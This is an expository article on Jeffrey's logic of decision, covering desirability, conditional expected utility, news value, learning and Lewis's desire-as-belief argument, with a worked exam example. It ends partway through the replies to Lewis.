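# Jeffrey's Logic of Decision and Conditional Expected Utility

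## Probabilities, utilities and propositions

Jeffrey's logic of decision is a theory of rational preference under uncertainty, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It is part of decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. Most versions of decision theory distinguish the acts a person can choose, the states the world might be in, and the outcomes she cares about. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, which are true or false, and which a person can both believe and want to some degree. He valued a proposition by averaging the values of the ways it could be true, weighting each by its probability given that the proposition is true. This average is the formal core of evidential decision theory, the rule to choose the option with the highest such value.

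Attempts to measure belief and desire through preference predate Jeffrey. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey sketched how a person's preferences among gambles could fix her degrees of belief, though he never gave a full proof, as Bradley (2004) points out in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a full proof for a different set of axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and his version became standard in economics. Jeffrey's book followed in 1965. It rests on a theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker published in 1966 and restated for philosophers in 1967: if preferences among propositions obey certain axioms, some pair of probability and desirability functions describes them. By the second edition in 1983, Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an act is evidence about a state of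 the world that it cannot affect, had convinced Jeffrey that his original rule does not always pick the best act. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes the repair Jeffrey tried, which requires that an act still be the best one on the supposition that the agent has chosen it.

### Decision tables

In this literature, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a particular person is that something is true. An expectation is an average of the possible values of a quantity, weighted by the person's confidence in each. In an example from Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, an investor can sell a share for $100 if the company reports good earnings and for $10 if it reports bad ones, and she is 40% confident of good earnings. Her expectation is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = $46, although she will never receive that amount for the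 share.

Titelbaum's next case, however, shows why money is a poor measure of what people want. It is late and cold, the bus costs one dollar, and you have no money. A stranger offers you either a dollar or the flip of a fair coin that pays $2.02 on heads. The coin flip has the higher expected value in dollars ($1.01), but any sensible person would take the dollar. Decision theorists therefore use a second scale, utility, to measure how much the money is worth to you. If the first dollar is worth 100 units and $2.02 is worth 102, the coin flip has an expected utility of 51 and the certain dollar has 100.

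The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the usual method of assigning utilities with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok is then 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. Both scales represent the same preferences, because the zero point and the unit are conventions, as with temperature. Only the relative sizes of the gaps carry information about her.

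With probabilities and utilities in hand one can draw up a decision table. The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and each cell holds the utility of the outcome that the act has in that state. Titelbaum's table is about an umbrella:

| | rain (probability 0.30) | dry (probability 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| take it | 0 | −1 |
| leave it | −10 | 0 |

To evaluate a row, multiply each utility by the probability of its column and add:

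U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

Here f is an act, s ranges over the states, f(s) is the outcome of f when s is the actual state, u(f(s)) is the utility of that outcome, and P(s) is the probability of s. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.30 × (−10) + 0.70 × 0 = −3. Taking it is therefore the better choice, although it probably won't rain.

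This is Savage's formula, which can be called the state-by-state formula because it works through the table one state at a time. It gives each column a single probability and uses it in every row. This is harmless in the umbrella example, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

### Propositions, worlds and conditional probability

Jeffrey's own framework also uses possible worlds and propositions. A possible world is a complete way things could be, with every question settled. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all worlds with rain tomorrow. Logical operations then become operations on sets. "A and B" is the overlap of A and B, "A or B" is the two sets combined, and "not A" is everything outside A. A collection of propositions that contains the "and", "or" and "not" of all its members is called a Boolean algebra. Its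 members include the tautology, T, which is true in every world, and the empty set, which is true in none.

Two propositions are incompatible if they share no world. A partition is a set of mutually incompatible propositions, one of which must be true, like the possible suits of a card drawn from a pack. The probabilities of the members of a partition add up to 1.

The notion that does most of the work in Jeffrey's theory is conditional probability. The probability of B given A is

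P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

and it is defined when P(A) is above zero. In terms of sets: throw away all the worlds where A is false, and see what share of the remaining probability lies in worlds where B is true.

Jeffrey's theory is distinctive in placing the agent's own conduct in the same space as everything else. In *Decision*, a later restatement of the 1965 theory, Jeffrey calls this a naturalistic view of the decision-maker. Each point of the space represents a particular choice of hers together with a particular state of the rest of nature. An option is then a proposition like any other, and to choose is to decide to make some proposition true. Preferences also extend to propositions that aren't options. Jeffrey remarks that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you can't affect the weather.

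### The student and the exam

Take a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. She cares about two things, passing and not having to study, so four kinds of world are enough. (Each "world" below is really a large class of worlds, but the differences inside a class are ones she does not care about.)

| World | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| study and pass | 8 | 0.40 |
| study and fail | −2 | 0.10 |
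| not study and pass | 10 | 0.15 |
| not study and fail | 0 | 0.35 |

Passing adds 10 to the utility and studying subtracts 2. The probabilities come from three of her judgments: she is as likely to study as not, P(study) = 0.5; she will probably pass if she studies, P(pass given study) = 0.8; and she will probably fail if she does not, P(pass given not study) = 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities gives the four entries. The first, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

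These four worlds generate sixteen propositions, since each world is either in a given set or out of it. "Pass" is the set containing the first and third worlds, so its probability is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. "Study" and "not study" form a partition, as do "pass" and "fail".

Jeffrey accepts that the student has a probability for her own act, odd as that may seem, and expects it to change as she makes up her mind, with P(study) rising towards 1 or falling towards 0. In an ordinary decision problem the conditional probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, stay the same while this happens, so the starting value of 0.5 matters much less than it appears to.

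We can also calculate the probability that she studied from her result. It is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73, given that she passed, and 0.10 / 0.45, or about 0.22, given that she failed. Studying and passing therefore each raise the probability of the other. This relation is always symmetrical, as Jeffrey observes, so we cannot tell from these probabilities alone which of two correlated things causes the other.

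### The argument against studying

Now put the student's problem into a decision table, with passing and failing as the states.

| | pass | fail |
|---|---|---|
| study | 8 | −2 |
| not study | 10 | 0 |

The table supports an argument for not studying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student begins the argument by reasoning that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student finds "to her delight" that not studying is the dominant option. An act dominates another when it does better in every state, and here not studying does better by 2 in both columns.

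The state-by-state formula supports her conclusion. With probabilities of 0.55 for passing and 0.45 for failing, studying scores 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × (−2) = 3.5, and not studying scores 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5. If the probability of passing is p, studying scores 10p − 2 and not studying scores 10p, so not studying is always 2 ahead. In general, if both rows have the same weights, the row with the bigger number in every column must have the bigger total. Titelbaum calls the rule of choosing that row the Dominance Principle and warns that it gives very bad advice in some decision problems.

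Passing has a utility of 10 for the student. Studying lowers her utility by 2 but raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8, which adds 5 in expected utility, so ordinarily we would say she should study. The figure of 0.55 is an average of 0.8 and 0.3, weighted by how likely she is to study, and it is the wrong chance of passing whether or not she studies. Using it for both options removes the benefit of studying from the calculation and leaves only the loss of 2.

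The dominance argument sometimes reaches the right conclusion. If studying lowers utility by 2 and passing raises it by 10, studying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.2. The crude table therefore correctly favors going out for a student whose chance would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but it would favor going out whatever the two chances were.

Jeffrey made this point in the first chapter of *The Logic of Decision*, in a section headed "Dominance, and a Fallacy". *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blogger's account of the second edition, describes his example. The acts are to keep nuclear weapons or to disarm, and the states are war and peace. Suppose that disarmament is better in both states. Its advocate may then think that the exact utilities don't matter, since disarmament dominates. Jeffrey objects that this ignores deterrence. If keeping the weapons makes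 war less likely, an armed country has a better chance of peace, and that may outweigh the disadvantage of being armed in each state.

According to Jeffrey, the inference from dominance is correct if one adds the premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed" ("conditions" is his word for states). He also showed how the advocate of disarmament could try to defend that premise. She can concede that weapons deter deliberate attack but argue that they increase the risk of accidental war by as much. She may be right, but her argument then depends on how likely war is under each policy, which the utilities in the table don't determine.

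One of the two ways to fix the student's table is to keep the formula and change the columns. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in any adequate table to be independent of the acts. "Pass" and "fail" do not meet this condition, but states such as "she would pass either way", "she would pass only if she studied" and "she would fail either way" may meet it. Under the second of these, studying yields 8 and not studying yields 0, so not studying no longer dominates. Savage's theory can handle the exam in this way. But the student must find the right columns before she can calculate anything, and must have opinions about what would happen if she did things she may never do.

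"Independent" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the act has no influence on the state, or that the act is no evidence about the state. The difference hardly matters for the exam, because studying helps the student to pass and is also a sign that she will. It matters in Newcomb's problem, where the act is evidence about the state but has no influence on it. Causal decision theory, the main rival to evidential decision theory, grew out of the view that influence is what counts.

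Jeffrey kept the columns and changed the weights. Passing and failing can remain the columns if the row for studying uses 0.8 and 0.2 and the row for not studying uses 0.3 and 0.7. Each outcome is then weighted by its probability given the act, so we don't need to find states that the act does not affect.

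## How desirability is calculated

The weights in Jeffrey's version of the exam table follow from a single rule, which determines the value of "A or B" from the values and probabilities of A and B. Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition A its desirability, des(A). It measures how much an agent wants A to be true, given what she currently believes.

### The desirability axiom

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the rule with the example of a picnic that may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. The desirabilities of incompatible propositions can't be added the way their probabilities can. If you like Alder and Buckeye equally, "Alder or Buckeye" is as good as either park, not twice as good. If you prefer Alder, "Alder or Buckeye" falls somewhere between the two, and where it falls depends on your beliefs. If you are nearly sure that nobody will pick Buckeye,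 "Alder or Buckeye" is almost as good as Alder, because a picnic in one of the two would almost certainly be in Alder.

Jeffrey's desirability axiom turns this into an equation. If A and B are incompatible, and P(A) + P(B) is above zero, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose Alder is worth 10 to you and Buckeye 4, and their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.03, with the other 0.70 on Cedar. Then "Alder or Buckeye" is worth (0.27 × 10 + 0.03 × 4) / 0.30 = 9.4. Without the division by 0.30 the answer would be 2.82, which is lower than the value of the worse park. In general, without the division, every improbable proposition would get a value near zero, but being unlikely does not make something worthless. Dividing by P(A) + P(B) removes this effect by giving Alder a weight of 0.9 and Buckeye 0.1, which are their probabilities given that the picnic is in one of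 the two.

Multiplying both sides by P(A or B) gives a second version of the axiom, which is often easier to work with:

P(A or B) des(A or B) = P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)

The products of probability and desirability are therefore additive, although desirabilities themselves are not. Bradley (2006) states the axiom in this form in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* and traces it to a simpler idea, that a prospect is never better than the best way it could come true or worse than the worst way. Any weighted average satisfies that condition, and the axiom adds that the weights are the agent's own probabilities.

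### From the axiom to Jeffrey's formula

Let B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ be a partition, and let A be any proposition with positive probability. In the exam example, A could be "study" and the partition "pass" and "fail". The axiom then gives the desirability of A in five steps.

1. Exactly one of the Bs is true, so A is the same set of worlds as "A and B₁, or A and B₂, …, or A and Bₙ". These pieces are incompatible with each other. (We can drop any piece whose probability is zero, since it would have no weight.) A set of worlds has one desirability however we describe it, so we can work with the pieces in place of A.

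2. Split off the first piece, write R for the rest of A, and apply the axiom in its product form:
P(A) des(A) = P(A and B₁) des(A and B₁) + P(R) des(R)

3. Split the next piece off R in the same way, and continue until nothing remains:
P(A) des(A) = Σ P(A and Bᵢ) des(A and Bᵢ)

4. Divide both sides by P(A):
des(A) = Σ [P(A and Bᵢ) / P(A)] × des(A and Bᵢ)

5. The fraction in brackets is the definition of P(Bᵢ given A), so
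des(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ given A) × des(A and Bᵢ)

This is Jeffrey's formula, which doesn't assume that the Bs are independent of A. When they are independent, P(Bᵢ given A) equals P(Bᵢ), so every row of the table has the same weights and the formula reduces to the state-by-state one from the umbrella example.

We can also derive the axiom from Jeffrey's formula. For incompatible A and B, we apply the formula to "A or B", with "A" and "not A" as the partition. The part of "A or B" where A is true is A, and the part where A is false is B, so the formula reduces to the axiom. We can therefore take either one as basic.

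The finest partition consists of single worlds. If u(w) is the utility of world w, Jeffrey's formula becomes

des(A) = Σ P(w given A) × u(w)

In probability theory, this is the conditional expectation of utility given A, or E[u given A]. If there are so many worlds that each has probability zero, an integral replaces the sum, and the desirability of A is the integral of u over the worlds in A with respect to P, divided by P(A).

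The same quantity appears in Savage's framework. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, fix one act, so that each state of the world determines a consequence. They prove that conditional expected utility represents any ranking of events that satisfies certain axioms.

### The exam, worked in full

Each kind of world contributes its probability times its utility. In the student's case, studying and passing contributes 0.40 × 8 = 3.2, studying and failing 0.10 × (−2) = −0.2, passing without studying 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and failing without studying 0.35 × 0 = 0. A proposition's desirability is the sum of the contributions from the worlds where it is true, divided by the proposition's probability.

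| Proposition | Sum of contributions | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| not study | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 0.50 | 3 |
| pass | 3.2 + 1.5 = 4.7 | 0.55 | 8.55 |
| fail | −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.44 |
| T (study or not) | 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

With "pass" and "fail" as the partition, Jeffrey's formula gives studying a value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6 and not studying a value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Studying is ahead by 3, whereas the state-by-state formula put not studying ahead by 2.

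Passing is worth 8 to her if she studied and 10 if she didn't. Its desirability is 8.55, closer to 8, because she has probably studied if she passes. Failing has a desirability of −0.44, close to 0, because she probably didn't study if she fails, and failing without studying is worth 0 to her.

These two values depend on how likely she is to study. Suppose she becomes 90% sure that she will, while her chances of passing stay at 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. "Study and pass" then has probability 0.72, and "not study and pass" has 0.03. The desirability of passing falls to (0.72 × 8 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.75 = 8.08. Studying still has desirability 6, and not studying still has 3, because P(study) cancels out when we condition on what she does.

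### One scale for acts, events and outcomes

We have just used one rule to value two acts, two exam results and a tautology. Savage's theory instead assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to acts, which can lead to different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Jeffrey has no such division between desirability and "expected" desirability, because the propositions he averages over can themselves be uncertain prospects. For example, the student's 8 for studying and passing might be an average over a narrow pass and an excellent one.

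Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Jeffrey uses a single scale partly because whether something is a state or a consequence depends on who is deciding. Rain is a state of the world for a farmer, but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. Flooding in low-lying areas is a state for someone buying a house there and a consequence for environmental policymakers. Jeffrey can describe both cases with the same proposition and formula.

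More recent work in this framework therefore needs little extra structure to describe a choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) defines a decision problem as a Boolean algebra of possibilities, a probability function and a utility function on that algebra, and a partition that alone distinguishes the available acts from other propositions.

Every desirability in the table except those of the four worlds depends on probabilities, which may seem to mix up belief and desire. David Hume held that our basic desires don't depend on evidence, and that two people could agree about all the facts and still want different things. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that Hume's claim concerns basic desires, and that most of our desires are derived from others. For example, you want a hammer because you want to hang a picture and believe that a hammer will help.

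Suppose that you care only about being free from pain and being admired, and that being in pain is worth 1 to you if you are admired and −5 if you are not. Being in pain would then be worth 1 if you were certain that people in pain are admired, −5 if you were certain that they are not, and −2 if you thought the two equally likely. Yet your basic desires are the same in all three cases.

In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz calls the desirabilities of single worlds "basic values". A world can be true in only one way, so its value is not an average and doesn't depend on probabilities. Any assignment of basic values is compatible with any assignment of probabilities, and Jeffrey's formula then determines the desirability of everything else. In the student's case, the formula takes how much she cares about passing as given and uses her beliefs to calculate how desirable studying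 is.

### The zero point

The desirability of T, 4.5, is the average utility of all the worlds, weighted by how likely the student thinks each one is. It measures how well she expects things to go overall. Jeffrey makes this the zero point of his scale, so des(T) = 0.

He can do this because the zero of a utility scale is a convention, as with the holidays in Cardiff and Bangkok. If we subtract 4.5 from the utility of every world, every desirability also falls by 4.5, since the weights in an average add up to 1. The four worlds become 3.5, −6.5, 5.5 and −4.5. Studying becomes 1.5 and not studying −1.5, while passing becomes about 4.05 and failing about −4.94. The order of the propositions and the gaps between them stay the same. Bradley (2006) lists des(T) = 0 as an axiom because it matches the probability axiom P(T) = 1, but notes that Jeffrey usually treated it as a choice of scale.

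Why measure from the tautology? If desirability obeyed the same rules as probability, T would have the maximum value, and you would want "it will rain or it won't" at least as much as you want a dry day for your picnic. That is clearly wrong. In everyday speech it seems odd to want something that is certain at all, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers leaving the desirability of T undefined for that reason. It is more convenient, however, to give T a value and treat it as neutral, because T is true whatever happens and learning it would tell you nothing. (This is the idea behind reading desirability as news value.)

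*The Logic of Decision* calls a proposition good if its desirability is above that of T, bad if it is below, and indifferent if the two are equal. Jeffrey sets the desirability of T at zero, so good propositions have positive desirability and bad ones negative. For the student, studying and passing are each good, and not studying and failing are each bad. If she tosses a coin that has nothing to do with the exam, and she doesn't care how it lands, "heads" is indifferent, because the average utility of the worlds with heads is the same as the average over all worlds. The choice of zero is a convention, but it doesn't affect which propositions are good, because moving the scale up or down changes the desirability of T by the same amount as that of every other proposition.

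A proposition is "good" here if it is better than what the agent expects overall, even if it is unpleasant. A patient who expects to die within a month would count "I will live for another year" as good, while a healthy person would count it as very bad.

### Good propositions have bad negations

If A is good, then not-A must be bad, provided that both have some probability. To see this, apply the axiom to A and not-A. Together they make up T, which has probability 1 and desirability 0, so

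P(A) des(A) + P(not A) des(not A) = 0

and therefore

des(not A) = −[P(A) / P(not A)] × des(A)

The fraction is positive, so des(A) and des(not A) have opposite signs. For the exam, the desirability of failing is −(0.55 / 0.45) × 4.05, or about −4.94, which agrees with the figure above. If A is indifferent, so is not-A.

Zero on Jeffrey's scale is the desirability you expect overall, so when a proposition and its negation differ in desirability, the less probable one lies farther from zero. If you are 99% sure of keeping your job and keeping it has a desirability of 1, then losing it has a desirability of −99. Keeping the job is only slightly better than what you expect overall because you already expect to keep it.

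The axiom therefore ties desirabilities to probabilities so closely that we can work backwards. Solving it for P(A), on any scale, gives

P(A) = [des(T) − des(not A)] / [des(A) − des(not A)]

as long as A and not-A differ in desirability. On the student's original scale, her probability of studying is (4.5 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0.5, as it should be. But this calculation starts from numerical desirabilities. If we know only the order in which she ranks the propositions, we know a good deal less.

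Apart from the rule about negation, "good" and "bad" mostly don't follow the rules of logic. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks its readers for counterexamples to three tempting principles, and the exam example provides all three. The first principle is that if "A and B" is good, A must be good. Passing without studying is good (5.5), but not studying is bad (−1.5). The same pair refutes the second principle, that if A is good, "A or B" must be good, because not studying amounts to "she passes without studying or fails without studying". The third is that if A and B are each good, "A and B" must be good. "She studies" is good, and so is "she either studies or passes, but not both". This second proposition covers studying and failing as well as passing without studying, and its desirability is (−0.2 + 1.5) / 0.25 = 5.2 on the original scale, or 0.7 on Jeffrey's. But both propositions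 are true only if she studies and fails, which is the worst of the four possibilities.

### The impossible proposition

An impossible proposition, such as "she passes and doesn't pass", is true in no world and has probability zero. Jeffrey leaves its desirability undefined because there are no worlds to average over, and the formula would require dividing zero by zero.

The axiom also can't determine a desirability for the impossible proposition, because any number would satisfy it. "A or the impossible proposition" is the same set of worlds as A. If we give the impossible proposition a desirability d, its term in the axiom is 0 × d = 0, and the equation reduces to des(A) = des(A), whatever d is.

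Ranking the impossible proposition without giving it a number also fails if we keep the principle that when two incompatible propositions differ in desirability, "one or the other" ranks strictly between them. If a proposition A ranked above or below the impossible proposition, then "A or the impossible proposition" would rank strictly between them. But that is equivalent to A, which can't rank above or below itself. The impossible proposition would therefore have to rank level with every other proposition, and the student would have to be indifferent between passing and failing.

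Jeffrey's theory excludes the impossible proposition from the preference ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the ranking includes only propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero, which raises a problem for acts she is certain she won't perform.

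## What news value measures and how it changes with learning

The student ranks passing above studying, but she can't just decide to pass, so this ranking can't be a choice between two options. In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey adopts Savage's suggestion to him that preferring A to B means preferring to learn that A is true over learning that B is true. The desirability of A measures its news value, or how welcome it would be to learn A. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, defines preference in the same way and adds that the agent compares the two pieces of news "all things considered". For example, when the student learns that she will study, she also takes into account that she will probably pass.

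News value is a probability-weighted average, as the desirability axiom requires. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley imagines someone who hears that a trip to the beach is planned. She loves the beach in the sun and hates it in the rain, so how good the news is depends on how likely she thinks sun and rain are. Newcomb's problem raises the separate question of whether she should also choose her acts by their news value.

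### Why old news is worth nothing

Any proposition you already know has desirability zero on Jeffrey's scale, as the tautology T does. If P(A) = 1, all the probability lies in worlds where A is true, so the average desirability over those worlds equals the average over all worlds, which is des(T) = 0.

News also loses value gradually as it becomes more certain. If the student becomes surer that she will study, while her chances of passing given each act stay the same, the news that she will study loses some of its value.

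| P(study) | Average over all worlds, original scale | des(study), Jeffrey's scale | des(not study), Jeffrey's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 0.99 | 5.97 | 0.03 | −2.97 |

The news that she will study is worth less and less, but it is always 3 better than the news that she won't. Only the zero point changes, because she expects things to go better overall as studying becomes more likely.

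Jeffrey concluded that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, compare this to Socrates's claim in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't already have. Jeffrey's conclusion applies to only one sense of "wanting", which depends on how far a proposition lies from what the agent expects. A healthy person who is almost certain of staying healthy can still want health in the sense of preferring it to illness by a wide margin, just as the student still prefers studying by 3.

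The gap in news value between two propositions can change when probabilities change. When P(study) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, passing falls from 4.05 to 2.38 on Jeffrey's scale and failing falls from −4.94 to −7.14, so the gap grows from 8.99 to 9.52. Failing is now worse news relative to passing because, if she fails, she is more likely to have studied for nothing.

### Desirability after learning

Suppose the student learns B and nothing else. Her new probability for each world is its old probability given B, so she rules out the worlds where B is false. If she still values each world as she did before, the average over the worlds where A is true is now des(A and B). The average over all the remaining worlds is des(B), which is therefore the new value of T. Subtracting it to bring T back to zero gives the rule for desirability after learning B:

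des_B(A) = des(A and B) − des(B)

If A is the same proposition as B, the result is zero, so B is worth nothing once she has learned it.

Suppose a source she trusts completely tells her before the exam that she will pass. On Jeffrey's scale, studying and passing has a desirability of 3.5 and passing has 4.05, so the desirability of studying is now 3.5 − 4.05 = −0.55. Learning that she will study would now be bad news, because the work would be unnecessary. The table also gives the values for the case where she learns that she will fail.

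| | Before learning her result | After learning that she will pass | After learning that she will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | 1.5 | −0.55 | −1.56 |
| not study | −1.5 | 1.45 | 0.44 |

Studying is better news by 3 before she learns her result, but not studying is better news by 2 once she learns it, whether she passes or fails. These rankings are consistent because, before she knows her result, the news that she will study is also evidence that she will pass. Once she knows the result, only the disutility of studying separates the two acts. The dominance argument against studying mistakenly uses the values in the last two columns to settle how she should rank the acts in the first.

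Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, argues for the rule by considering how the values of pieces of news combine. The value of learning that A and B are both true is the value of learning B plus the value of learning A once you know B. This needn't equal the sum of their separate values, because one can affect the value of the other, as sunshine improves a picnic. Bradley supports this with an argument about prices. Suppose you would pay more for A and B together than you would pay for B and then, given B, for A. A dealer could sell you the pair at your price and buy the parts back one at a time for less, leaving you with a certain loss. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, since truths are hard to buy and sell and the value of money isn't linear.

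Another common definition doesn't subtract des(B), and takes the desirability of A given B to be des(A and B). Schwarz argues that the two definitions differ only in scale, and credits the point to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977). Suppose that A and B are independent and worth $5 each. If you already have B, you would pay $5 for A, which agrees with Bradley's rule. Having both would be worth $10 to you, which agrees with the other definition. For any given B, the two definitions differ by the constant des(B), so they rank everything in the same order. When someone learns something, we can keep the values of the worlds fixed or keep T at zero, but we can't generally do both.

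Bradley agrees that preferences can't be used to choose between the two definitions. Both imply that if you prefer white wine with fish and red wine with meat, you should prefer white once you learn that your hosts are serving fish. Bradley prefers his own definition because it keeps the tautology at the same value whatever you learn. The choice of scale is harmless here, but it matters in the debate about whether desires are beliefs.

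### Learning without certainty

People often learn something without becoming certain of it. Ramsey gave the example of someone who thinks that he perceives or remembers something but isn't sure. To deal with such cases, Jeffrey developed a theory he called probability kinematics. Suppose that an experience changes your probabilities for the members of a partition A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ to new values Q(Aᵢ). If your probabilities given each Aᵢ stay the same, your new probability for any proposition B is

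Q(B) = Σ P(B given Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

Ordinary learning is the special case where one member of the partition gets a probability of 1.

Suppose the student gets a hint that raises her probability of passing from 0.55 to 0.9. Her probability that she will study is still 0.73 given that she passes and 0.22 given that she fails. Her new probability of studying is therefore 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.22, or about 0.68.

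Bradley gives a matching rule for desires. With T at zero, the new desirability of X is

des_new(X) = Σ Q(Aᵢ given X) × des(X and Aᵢ) − k

where k = Σ Q(Aᵢ) × des(Aᵢ). He describes k as the amount by which the world has turned out to be better or worse than the agent believed. For the student, k is 0.9 × 4.05 + 0.1 × (−4.94), or about 3.15. The new desirability of studying is 0.03 and that of not studying is −0.05, so she is almost indifferent between the two pieces of news. Given the hint, her chance of passing is about 0.97 if she studies and 0.76 if she doesn't. The difference is worth only slightly more than the 2 that studying costs.

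This calculation is correct only if the hint doesn't change her probabilities given passing and given failing. If she instead hears that the exam will be easy, she may conclude that her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.8 if she doesn't. On the original scale, studying is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 and not studying is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. She now prefers not to study, and passing is weaker evidence that she studied than it was before. She has learned about the link between studying and passing, so a rule that only redistributes probability between "pass" and "fail" would give the wrong answer.

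Bradley distinguishes two ways in which a change in belief can affect a desire. One is by changing what you expect if the desired proposition is true. In his example, a friend invites him to lunch and will serve either pizza, which he likes, or a homemade lasagne that he can hardly eat. When his wife reminds him that the friend served lasagne last time, he becomes certain that it will be pizza this time, and the invitation becomes more attractive.

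Learning something can also change how much you want something that is probabilistically independent of it. Bradley has hay fever, so learning that the pollen count is low makes eating lunch outside a better prospect for him. It doesn't make eating outside any more likely, because his friend decides whether to serve lunch there without checking the count.

### How the news arrives

Bradley also objects, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, that news value usually tracks desirability but doesn't constitute it, because how you learn something may tell you more than the thing itself. His example is someone who believes he is isolated. A castaway, say, may not care whether it rained in London today, but any message about London's weather would be wonderful news, since it would mean someone had found him. The value of receiving the message is then much greater than the desirability of rain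 in London.

Learning can also affect a person in ways that have nothing to do with evidence. In the 2007 paper, Bradley mentions learning that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it, and learning about the effects of alcohol by drinking too much. Learning in these ways may greatly change a person's beliefs and desires, but not because of what the proposition learned implies.

One reply to the castaway example is that he learns both that it rained in London and that someone has sent him a message. Jeffrey's theory gives this combined proposition a different desirability from "it rained in London" alone, because the desirability of a proposition is the value of learning that proposition and nothing more. But some propositions can't be learned in this way. For example, the castaway could not learn from a true message that nobody will ever contact him.

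Joyce's account avoids this difficulty because it relies on supposition, and we can suppose things that we could never learn. On his view, "all value is news value" seen from some epistemic perspective. For an act, that is the perspective of someone who supposes that she performs it. He thinks that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about which kind of supposition to use. This seems to me a good defense of Jeffrey's formula, but it concedes most of Bradley's point. If what matters is a proposition's value on the supposition that it is true, then receiving news helps illustrate desirability but is not what desirability consists in.

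### Lewis's argument that desire is not belief

If learning can change a person's desires this much, one might wonder whether a desire is a kind of belief. Humeans say it isn't, and that beliefs move us to act only by serving desires we already have. In "Desire as Belief" (1988), the American philosopher David Lewis considers a vote on which of two candidates to hire. You would like Neiss as a colleague and can't stand Meane, but you believe hiring Meane would be better, and you vote for Meane. An anti-Humean says your belief about what is good moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate also moved you.

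Lewis then turns the anti-Humean view into an equation and tries to refute it. Let G be the proposition that A is good, and measure desirability from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis holds that, for any rational person, des(A) = P(G). She desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reconstruct the simplest version of Lewis's argument, from his 1996 sequel:

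1. According to the thesis, des(A) = P(G).
2. The thesis still applies after she learns A, so des_A(A) = P(G given A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is, so des_A(A) = des(A). Lewis's critics call this assumption Invariance.
4. Therefore P(G given A) = P(G), and A and G are independent.
5. This must remain true whatever she learns. But if she learns "A or G", it stops being true.

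To see why the last step holds, let A be "I study", with probability 0.5, and let G be "studying is good", with probability 0.6. If the two are independent, "A or G" has probability 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8. When the student learns "A or G", the probability of G rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, but the probability of G given A is still 0.6, because A implies "A or G". Her desire to study would then have to be 0.75 by step 1 and 0.6 by steps 2 and 3. Lewis concludes that no rational person who updates her beliefs by conditioning can satisfy the thesis, except in trivial cases.

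### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 3. In Jeffrey's theory, learning A makes A as desirable as the tautology, so the desirability of passing falls from 4.05 to 0 when the student learns that she will pass. Lewis's scale from 0 to 1 doesn't put the tautology at zero, but they argue that this makes no difference. The tautology is certain whatever she learns, so its desirability should stay the same, and the desirability of A must then change unless the two were already equally desirable.

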